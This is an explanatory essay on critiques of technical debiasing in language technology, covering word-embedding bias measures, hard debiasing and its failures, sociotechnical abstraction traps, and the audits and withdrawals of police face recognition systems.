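# Fairness scholars' critiques of technical debiasing, and whether AI alignment researchers overlooked them

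## What is debiasing, and what does it leave in place?

Debiasing means changing word vectors, training data or a model so that a chosen measure of social bias falls. It became a busy area of research in language technology after 2016, when two groups of computer scientists showed that programs which learn word meanings from ordinary text also learn its stereotypes. One of the groups also published a method for removing them. By 2019 other computer scientists had found much of the stereotyping still present in the treated vectors. Fairness scholars (researchers from computer science, law and the social sciences who study the social effects of computing) objected instead that the harm had never been in the vectors. It is an open question whether their objection also applies to the training that makes chatbots refuse harmful requests, and whether alignment researchers, who work on making advanced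 AI systems pursue intended goals, overlooked it.

### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. A program computes the list from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text (a corpus), so words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" get similar vectors even if they rarely appear in the same sentence, because similar words surround them. Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used programs, typically give each word about 300 numbers. Developers have used such vectors in web search, document sorting and résumé parsing.

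To compare two words, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They multiply the vectors' corresponding numbers, add up the products and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. If every vector has length 1, the division is unnecessary.

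Differences between vectors also carry information. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest other word is "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic, in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, produced the analogy in their title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*

That analogy is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the standard code never returns a word from the question. When they removed that restriction, the answer for "woman" was "computer programmer". They accepted that embeddings encode human biases but doubted that analogies are a good way to detect them.

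A sturdier test came from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair concepts, to detect attitudes that people do not report. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) puts cosines in place of reaction times. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B, the association is

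s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B.

The tester averages s over each of two sets of target words, then divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of s across all the targets. The result is an effect size with a maximum of 2. Caliskan and colleagues got 1.81 with eight male and eight female first names as targets, and career and family words as attributes. They also found that the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. Google Translate showed the same pattern when it turned two Turkish sentences with a genderless pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse", and the word vectors almost perfectly predicted which pronoun an occupation would get.

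### Removing the gender direction

In its simplest form, the gender direction is the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". To depend less on one pair, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten, including woman and man, mother and father, and Mary and John, and extracted the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the ten differences (the first principal component). They then measured a word's bias as its projection on this direction, or how far its vector extends in that direction. For vectors of length 1, the projection is a cosine. The average size of the projection across 327 occupation words was 0.08.

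Their main method, hard debiasing, has two steps. The first takes the vector of each word that should be gender-neutral, subtracts its component along the gender direction, and rescales the result to length 1. The second adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender. Crowd workers in the United States judged 19% of the top 150 he–she analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

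The method scores perfectly on the projection measure because every neutral word ends at exactly zero. That score can mean little, as an invented example shows. Each word in the example has three coordinates, and the first represents gender, with negative values for female and positive values for male.

| Word | Original vector | First coordinate removed | Length restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
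| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.768, 0.224) | (0, 0.768, 0.224) | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
| captain | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

Measured bias falls from 0.6 to zero for all three words. But the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" falls only from 0.97 to 0.96, while the cosine between "nurse" and "captain" is 0. Someone who saw only the last column, which has no gender coordinate, would still group the two stereotypically female jobs together and leave out the male one.

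Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed something similar, which they called indirect bias. They measured it as the share of the similarity between two words that disappears when the gender direction is removed. In their data, this share was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". In the example above, it is only about 1.5% for "nurse" and "receptionist", so a grouping can follow gender closely and hardly register on this measure either.

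### The groups that survive

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether real embeddings behave like the toy one. They took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words by the original projection, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the vectors into two groups without access to the gender labels. The groups matched the original labels for 99.9% of the words before hard debiasing and 92.5% after it, compared with 50% expected by chance.

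They took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a classifier on the vectors of 1,000 of them, and tested how well it predicted the original gender leaning of the other 4,000. It was right 98.25% of the time on the untreated vectors and 88.88% on the debiased ones. A rival method from 2018, which trains GloVe to concentrate gender in one coordinate that users can then discard, did worse, because the classifier was still right 96.53% of the time.

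It is unclear how much of this residue should be called bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues observed that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but the words also belong together for reasons unrelated to gender, and any method that separated them would damage the embedding. Gonen and Goldberg were mainly concerned about a résumé classifier that learns from past hiring decisions to favour men, using words that merely tend to go with men. They worried less about "he" and "she", or about analogies, which they called "party tricks". Why the words cluster matters little if the classifier can use the clusters as a substitute for gender. Their experiments show that it could, but they did not build the classifier or measure how much discrimination would follow in practice.

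### The defence of projection, and better erasers

In the same year, *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) supported the method by proving that, under certain conditions, subtracting a projection is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus.

The proof is short. Word2vec (in its common form) and GloVe in effect factorise a large table M, which records how strongly each word co-occurs with each other word. The entry for w and x is the product of w's vector with a second vector for x, its context vector. Call w unbiased with respect to the pair "man" and "woman" if M(w, man) = M(w, woman). If context vectors are just word vectors multiplied by a constant λ, then

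M(w, man) − M(w, woman) = λ · w · (man − woman).

Projection makes the right-hand side zero, so the two entries are equal, as they would be if the corpus had linked w equally to men and women.

The theorem's guarantee holds only if the factorisation is exact, the vectors keep their original lengths, and the user removes the whole space spanned by the pair differences. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled their vectors to length 1 and removed one component, so the guarantee does not cover their procedure. It also applies only to the listed pairs, so a word made neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policeman" over "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that this may explain the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found. More simply, both results can be true because the theorem's definition of "unbiased" requires a corpus to mention nurses equally often with men and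 with women, but does not limit how often it mentions them alongside receptionists.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that WEAT overestimates bias when the attribute words differ in frequency, and that with one-word sets its effect size is always at the maximum in one direction or the other. They could make "door" come out more male than "curtain" by using "masculine" and "feminine" as the attribute words, and more female by using "woman" and "man". These problems call for caution about WEAT scores from small or unbalanced word lists. They do not affect the clustering and classifier results, which do not use WEAT.

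Later methods removed gender more thoroughly. In the first of them, *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, including Gonen and Goldberg, trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers for 35 rounds. The clusters almost disappeared, and a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network, which can pick up nonlinear patterns, still predicted gender correctly 85% of the time.

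The method also changed a system's decisions, which the earlier work had not shown. The team applied it to a system that used Google's language model BERT to guess people's professions from short biographies. The typical gap between men and women in how often the system recognised the right profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while overall accuracy dropped from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Later methods removed more gender information. *LEACE* (2023) erased gender from BERT's last layer to the point that linear classifiers could predict it no better than chance, while changing the vectors only slightly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reported almost full erasure of gender from GloVe vectors even against nonlinear classifiers, though stronger erasure meant keeping fewer dimensions. Gonen and Goldberg's figures therefore show how two particular methods performed, not the most that erasure can achieve.

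Newer models compute a fresh vector for a word each time it appears, but many language tasks still use fixed vectors, which take less computing power, according to *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026). In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed principal components of the gender differences one after another from GloVe, word2vec and FastText, a similar program. The first component held about 48% of the variance, and removing it took the projection measure nearly to zero in all three embeddings. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, while each further removal distorted the relations between words a little more. The original method therefore reliably reduces bias as its inventors measured it, but the associations that Gonen and Goldberg cared about are spread across more than one direction.

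### A failed fix and a misplaced one

The argument so far is about measurement. Gonen and Goldberg objected that hard debiasing fails by a better measure than the one its inventors chose, and a better eraser can partly answer them. Sociotechnical critics judge a technology together with the people, institutions and power relations around it. No eraser can answer their objection, because they argue that even a fix that passed every measure would miss the harm.

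Suppose a résumé screener uses vectors from which no classifier can recover gender. The employer may still be selecting for a career pattern that suited an earlier, mostly male workforce. Rejected applicants may have no one to appeal to, and nobody may have asked whether a program should rank them at all. Further tests on the vectors would not reveal any of these problems. The best-known version of this critique in language technology comes from Su Lin Blodgett and co-authors, who surveyed 146 papers on bias in the field in 2020.

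Caliskan and colleagues had already made part of this argument in 2016. They called debiasing "fairness through blindness" and doubted that anyone could specify prejudice in an algorithm, since societies disagree about it and change their minds. A historian of job advertisements needs the same associations that would be unjust in screening job applicants. *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a Princeton CITP blog post by one of the three researchers, proposed leaving the representation alone and changing "how or whether" a system acts on it, with ethicists and domain experts involved.

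The post also argued that debiasing necessarily harms meaning, but later evidence is mixed. Ravfogel and colleagues found that their vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better after they removed gender (the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489), but their profession classifier lost accuracy. Kresin and colleagues saw steady distortion. The case for looking beyond the vectors does not depend on whether debiasing harms meaning.

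### From word vectors to safety training

Chatbots run on large language models, which developers first train to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Safety training then makes the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer wants. In a common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual set-up, the predicted probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), which rises with a's lead in score. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Unlike hard debiasing, RLHF does not delete a chosen direction, but it does train the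 model towards a chosen measure of good behaviour, and biased associations can remain under acceptable answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a split between implicit and explicit measures of social bias.

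## Why do fairness scholars say the harm is not in the vectors?

Fairness scholars argue that harm begins when somebody builds the vectors into a program and an institution uses that program on people, for example to screen job applicants. A bias score computed on the vectors is therefore at best a proxy for harm, and anyone who relies on it has to show that lower scores go with less harm. These scholars conclude that much research on debiasing has looked for the harm in the wrong place. Since 2020, computer scientists have tested part of this argument by checking whether scores on vectors predict what programs do, but the rest of the argument depends on what counts as harm.

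### Two kinds of harm

A system causes allocational harm when it distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly between groups. For example, an employer's program might reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Representational harm means demeaning a group, stereotyping it or leaving it out, which a search engine or translation program can do even when no goods are at stake.

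In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) used this distinction to sort 146 papers on social bias in language technology. They searched the field's main archive for papers from before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness", followed citations to and from those papers, and excluded work on speech. Embeddings were the most common topic, with 54 papers. For each paper, they recorded why the researchers said the bias mattered and what the technique measured or reduced.

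| Category | Papers giving it as a motive | Papers whose technique addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

A paper could fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 146. A "questionable correlation" is a link between a system's behaviour and language typical of some group.

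Of the papers Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, thirty gave the unfair distribution of goods as a reason for the work, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. In 32% of the papers, they found no apparent normative motive, and the researchers were often concerned with system performance instead. In 16%, researchers argued that stereotypes in a model could indirectly lead to a loss of goods, usually through a résumé filter, but many never measured that loss. These counts show a mismatch between aims and methods, but only experiments can settle whether lowering a vector score reduces harm.

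Blodgett and colleagues wanted researchers to keep studying stereotypes, and not only decisions about jobs and loans. They argued that representational harm matters in its own right, because language is one way societies rank groups. People pass on beliefs about groups through language, and they often judge speakers by their way of speaking.

The scholars' main example is African-American English. Programs that detect abusive language rate tweets in this variety as more offensive than other tweets. Platforms may then delete harmless posts, and speakers may have to change how they write. The ratings also repeat an old judgement that the variety is bad English, which already counts against its speakers in school, in court and when they look for housing. On this view, the judgement is itself a harm, even when no one is denied housing because of it.

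Part of the harm comes from how people label training data, not from the vectors. Blodgett and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and co-authors on people who label tweets to train programs that detect offensive language. Labelers who were told about possible dialect differences were significantly less likely to mark African-American English as offensive.

### Do scores on vectors predict what programs do?

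In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences. They knew of no study that had checked whether lower bias in embeddings means lower bias in the programs that use them.

They trained hundreds of models to find out. Some worked out which noun a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution), and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. To get a wide range of scores, they reduced and increased the bias in word2vec and FastText embeddings, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They avoided projection methods such as hard debiasing because Gonen and Goldberg had found that these leave a word's neighbours in place.

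For each embedding, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the WEAT score with the gap between groups in the program's precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that it flags). If WEAT were a good proxy, the score and the gap would rise together everywhere. In coreference, they had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec, but not with FastText. In English hate speech detection, the recall gap rose with WEAT when the team had moved the vectors and fell with it when they had changed the training text. For gender bias in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation. The team advised against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

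Katô and Miyao (2024) argue in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that this verdict was too sweeping. One of the earlier study's word lists tested whether embeddings associate maths with men and the arts with women, while its coreference test was about occupations. Katô and Miyao took their word lists from the coreference test and compared 45 embeddings. WEAT scores correlated with the coreference gap at 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the old lists.

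Matching the lists did not make the proxy reliable in hate speech detection, where the correlations stayed between about −0.2 and 0.3. Even in coreference, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on test material in a language model. When the two kinds of bias measure used different datasets, one accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the other (r² = 0.025).

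The link therefore exists where the program and the test do nearly the same thing, which is to tie an occupation to a gendered word. Katô and Miyao suggest that hate speech detection differs because a hateful word does not always make a hateful tweet. A résumé filter also judges whole texts, so it is probably more like the hate speech detector than the coreference program, though none of these teams tested one.

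Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment closest to a résumé filter in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, which developers train on general text and then fine-tune, or train further, for a particular task. Here the task was to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. An employer who used such a classifier to find candidates would miss some people because it failed to recognise their profession.

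Before fine-tuning, the team applied a projection method much like hard debiasing to the model, at up to 50 times the standard strength. This significantly reduced the model's association of occupations with "he" or "she" but hardly changed the finished classifier. Across 28 occupations, the gender gaps with the strongest treatment had a correlation of 0.96 with the gaps without treatment. Surgeons whose biographies had used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to have their profession recognised as those whose biographies had used "she".

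The biographies used for fine-tuning explained much more of the bias than the original model did. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. A change in the original model as large as debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% difference in that ratio. But balancing the biographies by gender did not help either. The gaps before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94. Steed and colleagues suggest that balancing the numbers does not change the wording of the biographies.

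The original model matters more in their other task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, and it flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups. The bias survived even when they removed every mention of those groups from the fine-tuning data. The model rated the single word "gay" as toxic. A version without the general training lost its earlier pattern of bias after the same removal. So the general training can introduce a bias that the fine-tuning data do not contain.

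Ravfogel and colleagues had more success, nearly halving the gender gap in a similar profession task, probably because they intervened later. They removed gender from the representation that the classifier read, whereas Steed and colleagues treated the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can bring the associations back. Jin and Barbieri (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, were more hopeful about early treatment. Steed and colleagues accept that an extra round of fine-tuning aimed at bias can help in later tasks.

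The experiments support the demand that researchers demonstrate the link between bias scores and harm for each use, but they do not show that a model's internals are irrelevant.

### What the traps add

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) would object to calling a résumé filter fair even if it passed every test of this kind and its shortlists were as fair as its vectors. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, they argued, having worked on fair machine learning themselves, that fairness is a property of a whole social system, such as employment or criminal justice, and that calling the tool inside it fair is a category error. Programmers learn to treat software as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. The paper describes five "abstraction traps", ways that a technical formulation of a social problem leaves out what matters.

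Their main example is the risk score that American judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The traps apply equally well to a hypothetical résumé filter built on debiased vectors. The filter shortlists 40 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 equally qualified female applicants.

A designer who checks only the shortlist has fallen into the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system that ought to be fair. Recruiters decide whom to interview, and if they call all 40 men on a balanced shortlist but only 30 of the 40 women, the employer has still treated women worse. Judges likewise follow risk scores in some cases and overrule them in others, so fair scores do not guarantee fair decisions.

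The vendor may then sell the filter to a hospital. The portability trap is the failure to see that a solution designed for one setting can mislead or do harm in another. A filter tuned to stop a software company from overlooking women may be wrong for nursing jobs, where men are the minority. The same problem arose when earlier researchers translated WEAT's word lists literally into Spanish, where the nouns for science and for art are almost all grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to get similar vectors, so the results were misleading, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to rewrite the lists.

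In the formalism trap, the designer replaces fairness with a formula. Under a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline, a selection rate below 80% of another group's is a warning sign. The recruiters' interviews fail this check, since 30 is 75% of 40. Some computer scientists have turned the guideline into a mathematical definition of bias, but in law, failing the check is only the first step. The employer may show that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants may then show that the employer refused an equally effective method that discriminates less. No one can settle either point by examining a shortlist, let alone a vector.

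Fairness formulas can also conflict, and mathematics alone does not determine which to use. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring filter loses their chance at the job, while wrongly accepting someone means an extra interview for the employer. In a bail hearing, wrongly rating someone as dangerous may keep that person in jail. Selbst and colleagues conclude that which errors to equalise depends on what each error does to people.

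Introducing the filter also changes the workplace, and overlooking this is the ripple effect trap. Applicants learn which phrases score well. Recruiters may stop reading applications that the filter ranks low, or come to value the qualities it can score over those it cannot. Managers and recruiters may argue over who controls the settings. Selbst and colleagues cite a study of two similar hospitals where radiologists and technicians used new CT scanners in their existing power struggle.

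The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best remedy may not involve technology. The employer might do better to drop unnecessary requirements from its advertisements or pay for more recruiters. A designer who starts with the filter and gradually adds social context never asks whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues advise particular caution where people disagree about what is fair, or where the setting is too complex to model.

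They support the traps with reasoning and case studies, but give no figures on how often designers fall into them. An employer could test claims that follow from some of the traps, for instance by comparing interview rates before and after introducing the filter. Solutionism is harder to test because it concerns options that nobody tried. The framework is still in use, and de Troya (2025) draws on it to explain how passing information between disciplines can remove details needed to understand a social problem.

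### Accurate and still unequal

*Conservative AI and social inequality*, by the sociologist Mike Zajko (2020), separates two meanings of bias that technical papers often conflate. Bias can mean inaccuracy, as when a filter overlooks the best-qualified candidate, or an undesirable pattern that the filter reproduces accurately. Better data can help with inaccuracy, but an accurate filter may still favour people whose families could afford good schools.

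Zajko points out that a hiring algorithm cannot separate a person's own efforts from the circumstances that made them possible. Treating equally qualified applicants equally does not address why some kinds of people are more often qualified. Changing that requires an idea of what a fairer society would look like, which a bias score does not provide.

Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023), in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, go further, tracing bias in language technology to centuries of racism, sexism and homophobia. In their view, the only way to fix it is to address those social problems and bring social scientists into the work. Their examples include an Amazon hiring tool that, according to a 2018 Reuters report, favoured men's CVs over those of women with the same skills and qualifications.

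A bias can have social causes and still be reduced by technical means. Even if a model favours men because of a long history of sexism, an engineer may be able to make it favour them less, as Ravfogel and colleagues did. The repair does not change who had the chance to become a surgeon. It can count as a partial success if the aim is to stop one program from making matters worse, but it achieves very little towards equality between men and women.

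### One score for many things

Scholars in the humanities have also questioned what the scores mean. An early critic was the digital humanities scholar Ben Schmidt, who objected in the Sapping Attention blog post *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016) that Caliskan and colleagues inferred the meaning of words from the similarity between vectors. He argued that embeddings summarise which words occur together and cannot prove a theory of meaning on their own. Finding prejudice in language also does not show that language is its source, since the prejudice and the language may both reflect something else in society.

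Schmidt also noticed that the assumption behind Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing method, taken to its limit, implies that anyone who can name a prejudice can remove it with linear algebra. He still found their work exciting and thought a job-recommendation engine should obviously be debiased.

In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) uses ideas from queer studies to develop the doubt about scores. One of the myths is that bias is categorical, either present or absent, and that a single score can capture it. Finding an association does not show whether or how it is harmful. For instance, Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan found in 2021 that names that rarely appear in the training text get more negative scores. A researcher who sees only the score may take this for hostility towards a group, when part of the problem is that the text rarely mentions its members.

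The other myth is that bias is zero-sum, so making the two sides equal removes it. Calado cites the pair "spinster" and "bachelor", of which only "spinster" is an insult. If hard debiasing made neutral words equally close to both, the insult would no longer appear in the vectors, but people would still use "spinster" as an insult.

Calado offers no experiment, and the criticism applies more to the scores than to some of the researchers who devised them, since Caliskan and colleagues had acknowledged that the same association can be useful in one setting and unjust in another. But the scores do lose information, as Calado points out. Underrepresentation and insult could both score 0.4, yet they would need different remedies.

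### The case for measuring and repairing anyway

The experiments that did most to discredit bias scores on vectors also relied on measurement. Steed and colleagues had to compare recognition rates for men and women to show that debiasing the model left the gap in place. An employer that changes its advertisements instead of its software also needs figures to learn whether the change worked.

The critics largely agree with this defence of measurement. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues asked for more test sets that show how programs treat different groups, because very few existed. Blodgett and colleagues objected to measuring what is convenient instead of what matters most. The defence therefore gives little support to scores on vectors, except as a description of the text the vectors come from. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend WEAT to social scientists for that purpose.

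Another reply concerns programs that produce text. When Google Translate turned a genderless Turkish sentence into "He is a doctor", the reader saw the stereotype directly, without an employer or court first acting on the output. If representational harm counts in its own right, as Blodgett and colleagues insist, then harm can lie partly in a program's output, and repairing the model may reduce it directly.

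The evidence against upstream repairs is also thinner for programs that write text, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested only programs that sort or label it. They mention other research on text-writing programs in which the embedding layer affected gender bias more than any other layer did. Steed and colleagues hold that a model's stereotypes are harmful even before anyone applies it, and that debiasing may help with this harm while doing little to make later decisions fairer. The claim that the harm is not in the vectors is therefore stronger for a résumé filter than for a translator or a chatbot.

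The critics' advice can also be hard to follow. Schmidt warned that telling engineers to consult ethicists before they change an embedding would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. He also thought that if engineers distributed the original vectors and left each user to correct them, in most cases nobody would. The advice to address five centuries of discrimination is even harder to follow for an engineer who must release a product next month.

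Selbst and colleagues concede that designing for every social circumstance is impossible and that some researchers have no chance to work with experts on the setting. They still ask designers to include at least one social element, such as the behaviour of recruiters, and to state the limits of any claim about fairness. They also suggest going through the traps in reverse order.

The employer would first ask whether it needs a résumé filter. It would then run a pilot to see how recruiters and applicants respond, and agree with the people affected on what fairness requires and how a rejected applicant can contest the result. After that, it would check the filter's assumptions against its own workplace, and count interviews and job offers as well as places on the shortlist. An employer could do all of this, but an engineer who publishes word vectors for unknown users controls little more than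 the vectors and the instructions that come with them.

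## Does repairing bias help unsuitable systems get deployed?

Some fairness scholars argue that removing bias from a harmful system can make matters worse, because the bias was what people objected to. Designers caught in the solutionism trap never consider whether the system should be built at all. The public may still raise that question, but fixing the bias can leave critics with fewer grounds for objecting. Police face recognition is a good test of this legitimacy argument because researchers measured the bias, companies reduced it, and police forces then decided whether to use the technology. The record gives the argument some support, but British police also kept using a system they knew was biased, so police sometimes use these systems even when the bias hasn't been fixed.

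The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Public objection to a system centres on its bias.
2. A repair answers that objection.
3. The remaining objections (surveillance, lack of consent, whether anyone should build the system at all) then lose force.
4. Therefore the repair makes the system easier to deploy.

Easier deployment is good if the system is good. Repairing a skin cancer detector that works poorly on dark skin, for example, is worthwhile. The argument applies only to systems that would be wrong to deploy even if they treated every group alike, and people disagree about which systems those are.

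### Bias as a diversion

Powles and Nissenbaum (2018), in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, described three problems with concentrating on bias. One is that treating bias as purely computational hides its social causes, a point Zajko and others later developed.

Powles and Nissenbaum also argue that a successful repair can do harm. They give the example of a face recognition system that works poorly on women of colour, who are scarce both in its training data and among its designers. If the designers add more of these women's faces to the data, whoever operates the system can recognise them more reliably, for whatever purpose. Powles and Nissenbaum conclude that the repair merely enlists designers "in perfecting vast instruments of surveillance and classification", and that minorities in particular face additional harms from becoming easier for machines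 to read.

They consider distraction the most dangerous problem. A company that admits to bias makes a "strategic concession", because it presents the trouble with AI as a fault it can work on while the rollout continues. Since technical fixes can never fully remove a social problem, the company can always report further progress, even if it has only moved the harm from some people to others. Meanwhile, lawyers, ethicists and journalists argue over rival fairness formulas when they might have asked "Should we be building these systems at all?" or how the harm to society compares with the private gains.

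The face recognition example depends on the repair working, but a failed repair takes up just as much of people's attention as a successful one, so the claim about distraction is hard to test. It is also unclear how far the distraction had gone, since plenty of people were evidently still asking whether to build these systems a year later. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) described a split between "bias-fixers", who included most of the big technology companies, and "bias-blockers", who wanted AI kept out of some high-stakes decisions altogether.

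### A fair way to mulch the elderly

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes a similar case through satire, written as a research paper. An invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns old people into food. Its algorithm searches communications and social media data for people with few social ties, a vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company brings in researchers, who review the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency, the three qualities that a widely used framework requires of an ethical system.

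The fairness test covers 900 people. The algorithm selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, 11.2% of African-American women who are not transgender, and at most 3.4% of any transgender or non-binary group. The researchers object to this bias against white men. The company therefore collects data on 3,000 more people, mainly from the other groups, and the rates now all lie between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white men is unchanged, so the algorithm has become fairer by selecting the other groups at higher rates.

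For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to dispute the decision. Relatives then have 30 days to appeal, and the company will supply another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables it considered, including the number of Christmas cards received. Members of the public can also try the model on a website, which gives the company more data.

The satire refutes the claim that passing such a review makes a system acceptable. One counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to do that. But a defender of audits can reply that fairness was only ever a necessary condition, and that such a review still improves a system with a decent purpose.

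A satire also cannot show that reviews win acceptance for real systems. In the story, the focus groups object to the idea itself, not to bias, and a granddaughter tells the researchers that she may not be comfortable eating her grandmother. The first premise of the legitimacy argument is therefore false in the example that seems to illustrate it. Keyes and colleagues do raise the legitimacy charge, through imagined critics who accuse the researchers of giving the company a "stamp of scientific approval". A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), extends the satire to language models with a mulching model that can adapt to any society's values about whom to mulch.

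### What the face audits changed

Audits of face software began to attract wide attention with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). *Gender Shades* tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Two existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels.

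Overall, the programs were right for 87.9% to 93.7% of the faces, but their accuracy differed greatly between groups. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for the groups that usually had the worst and best results.

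| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they did not have to give up accuracy for fairness. Raji and Buolamwini credit the public naming of several competitors at once. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests they are right, though there are no 2017 figures to show how fast those two were improving.

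The companies advertised the repairs. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had cut errors on darker-skinned people by up to 20 times, but the trade site ID Tech noted that Microsoft did not disclose the remaining differences. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers that its program gave with more than 99% confidence.

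IBM also built a more varied dataset, Diversity in Faces, from Flickr photographs. The people who uploaded the photographs had licensed them for sharing, but could not have foreseen or consented to this use. The attempt to reduce bias created a consent problem, much as Powles and Nissenbaum would have expected.

The second premise holds, at least for Microsoft and Face++, on the task the auditors tested, which was guessing a person's gender. But police want to identify people, which is a different task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, partly on whether they could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. A company could therefore close the publicized gap in gender classification and still sell police a product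 that misidentified some groups far more often than others.

### Withdrawal in the United States

In June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology.

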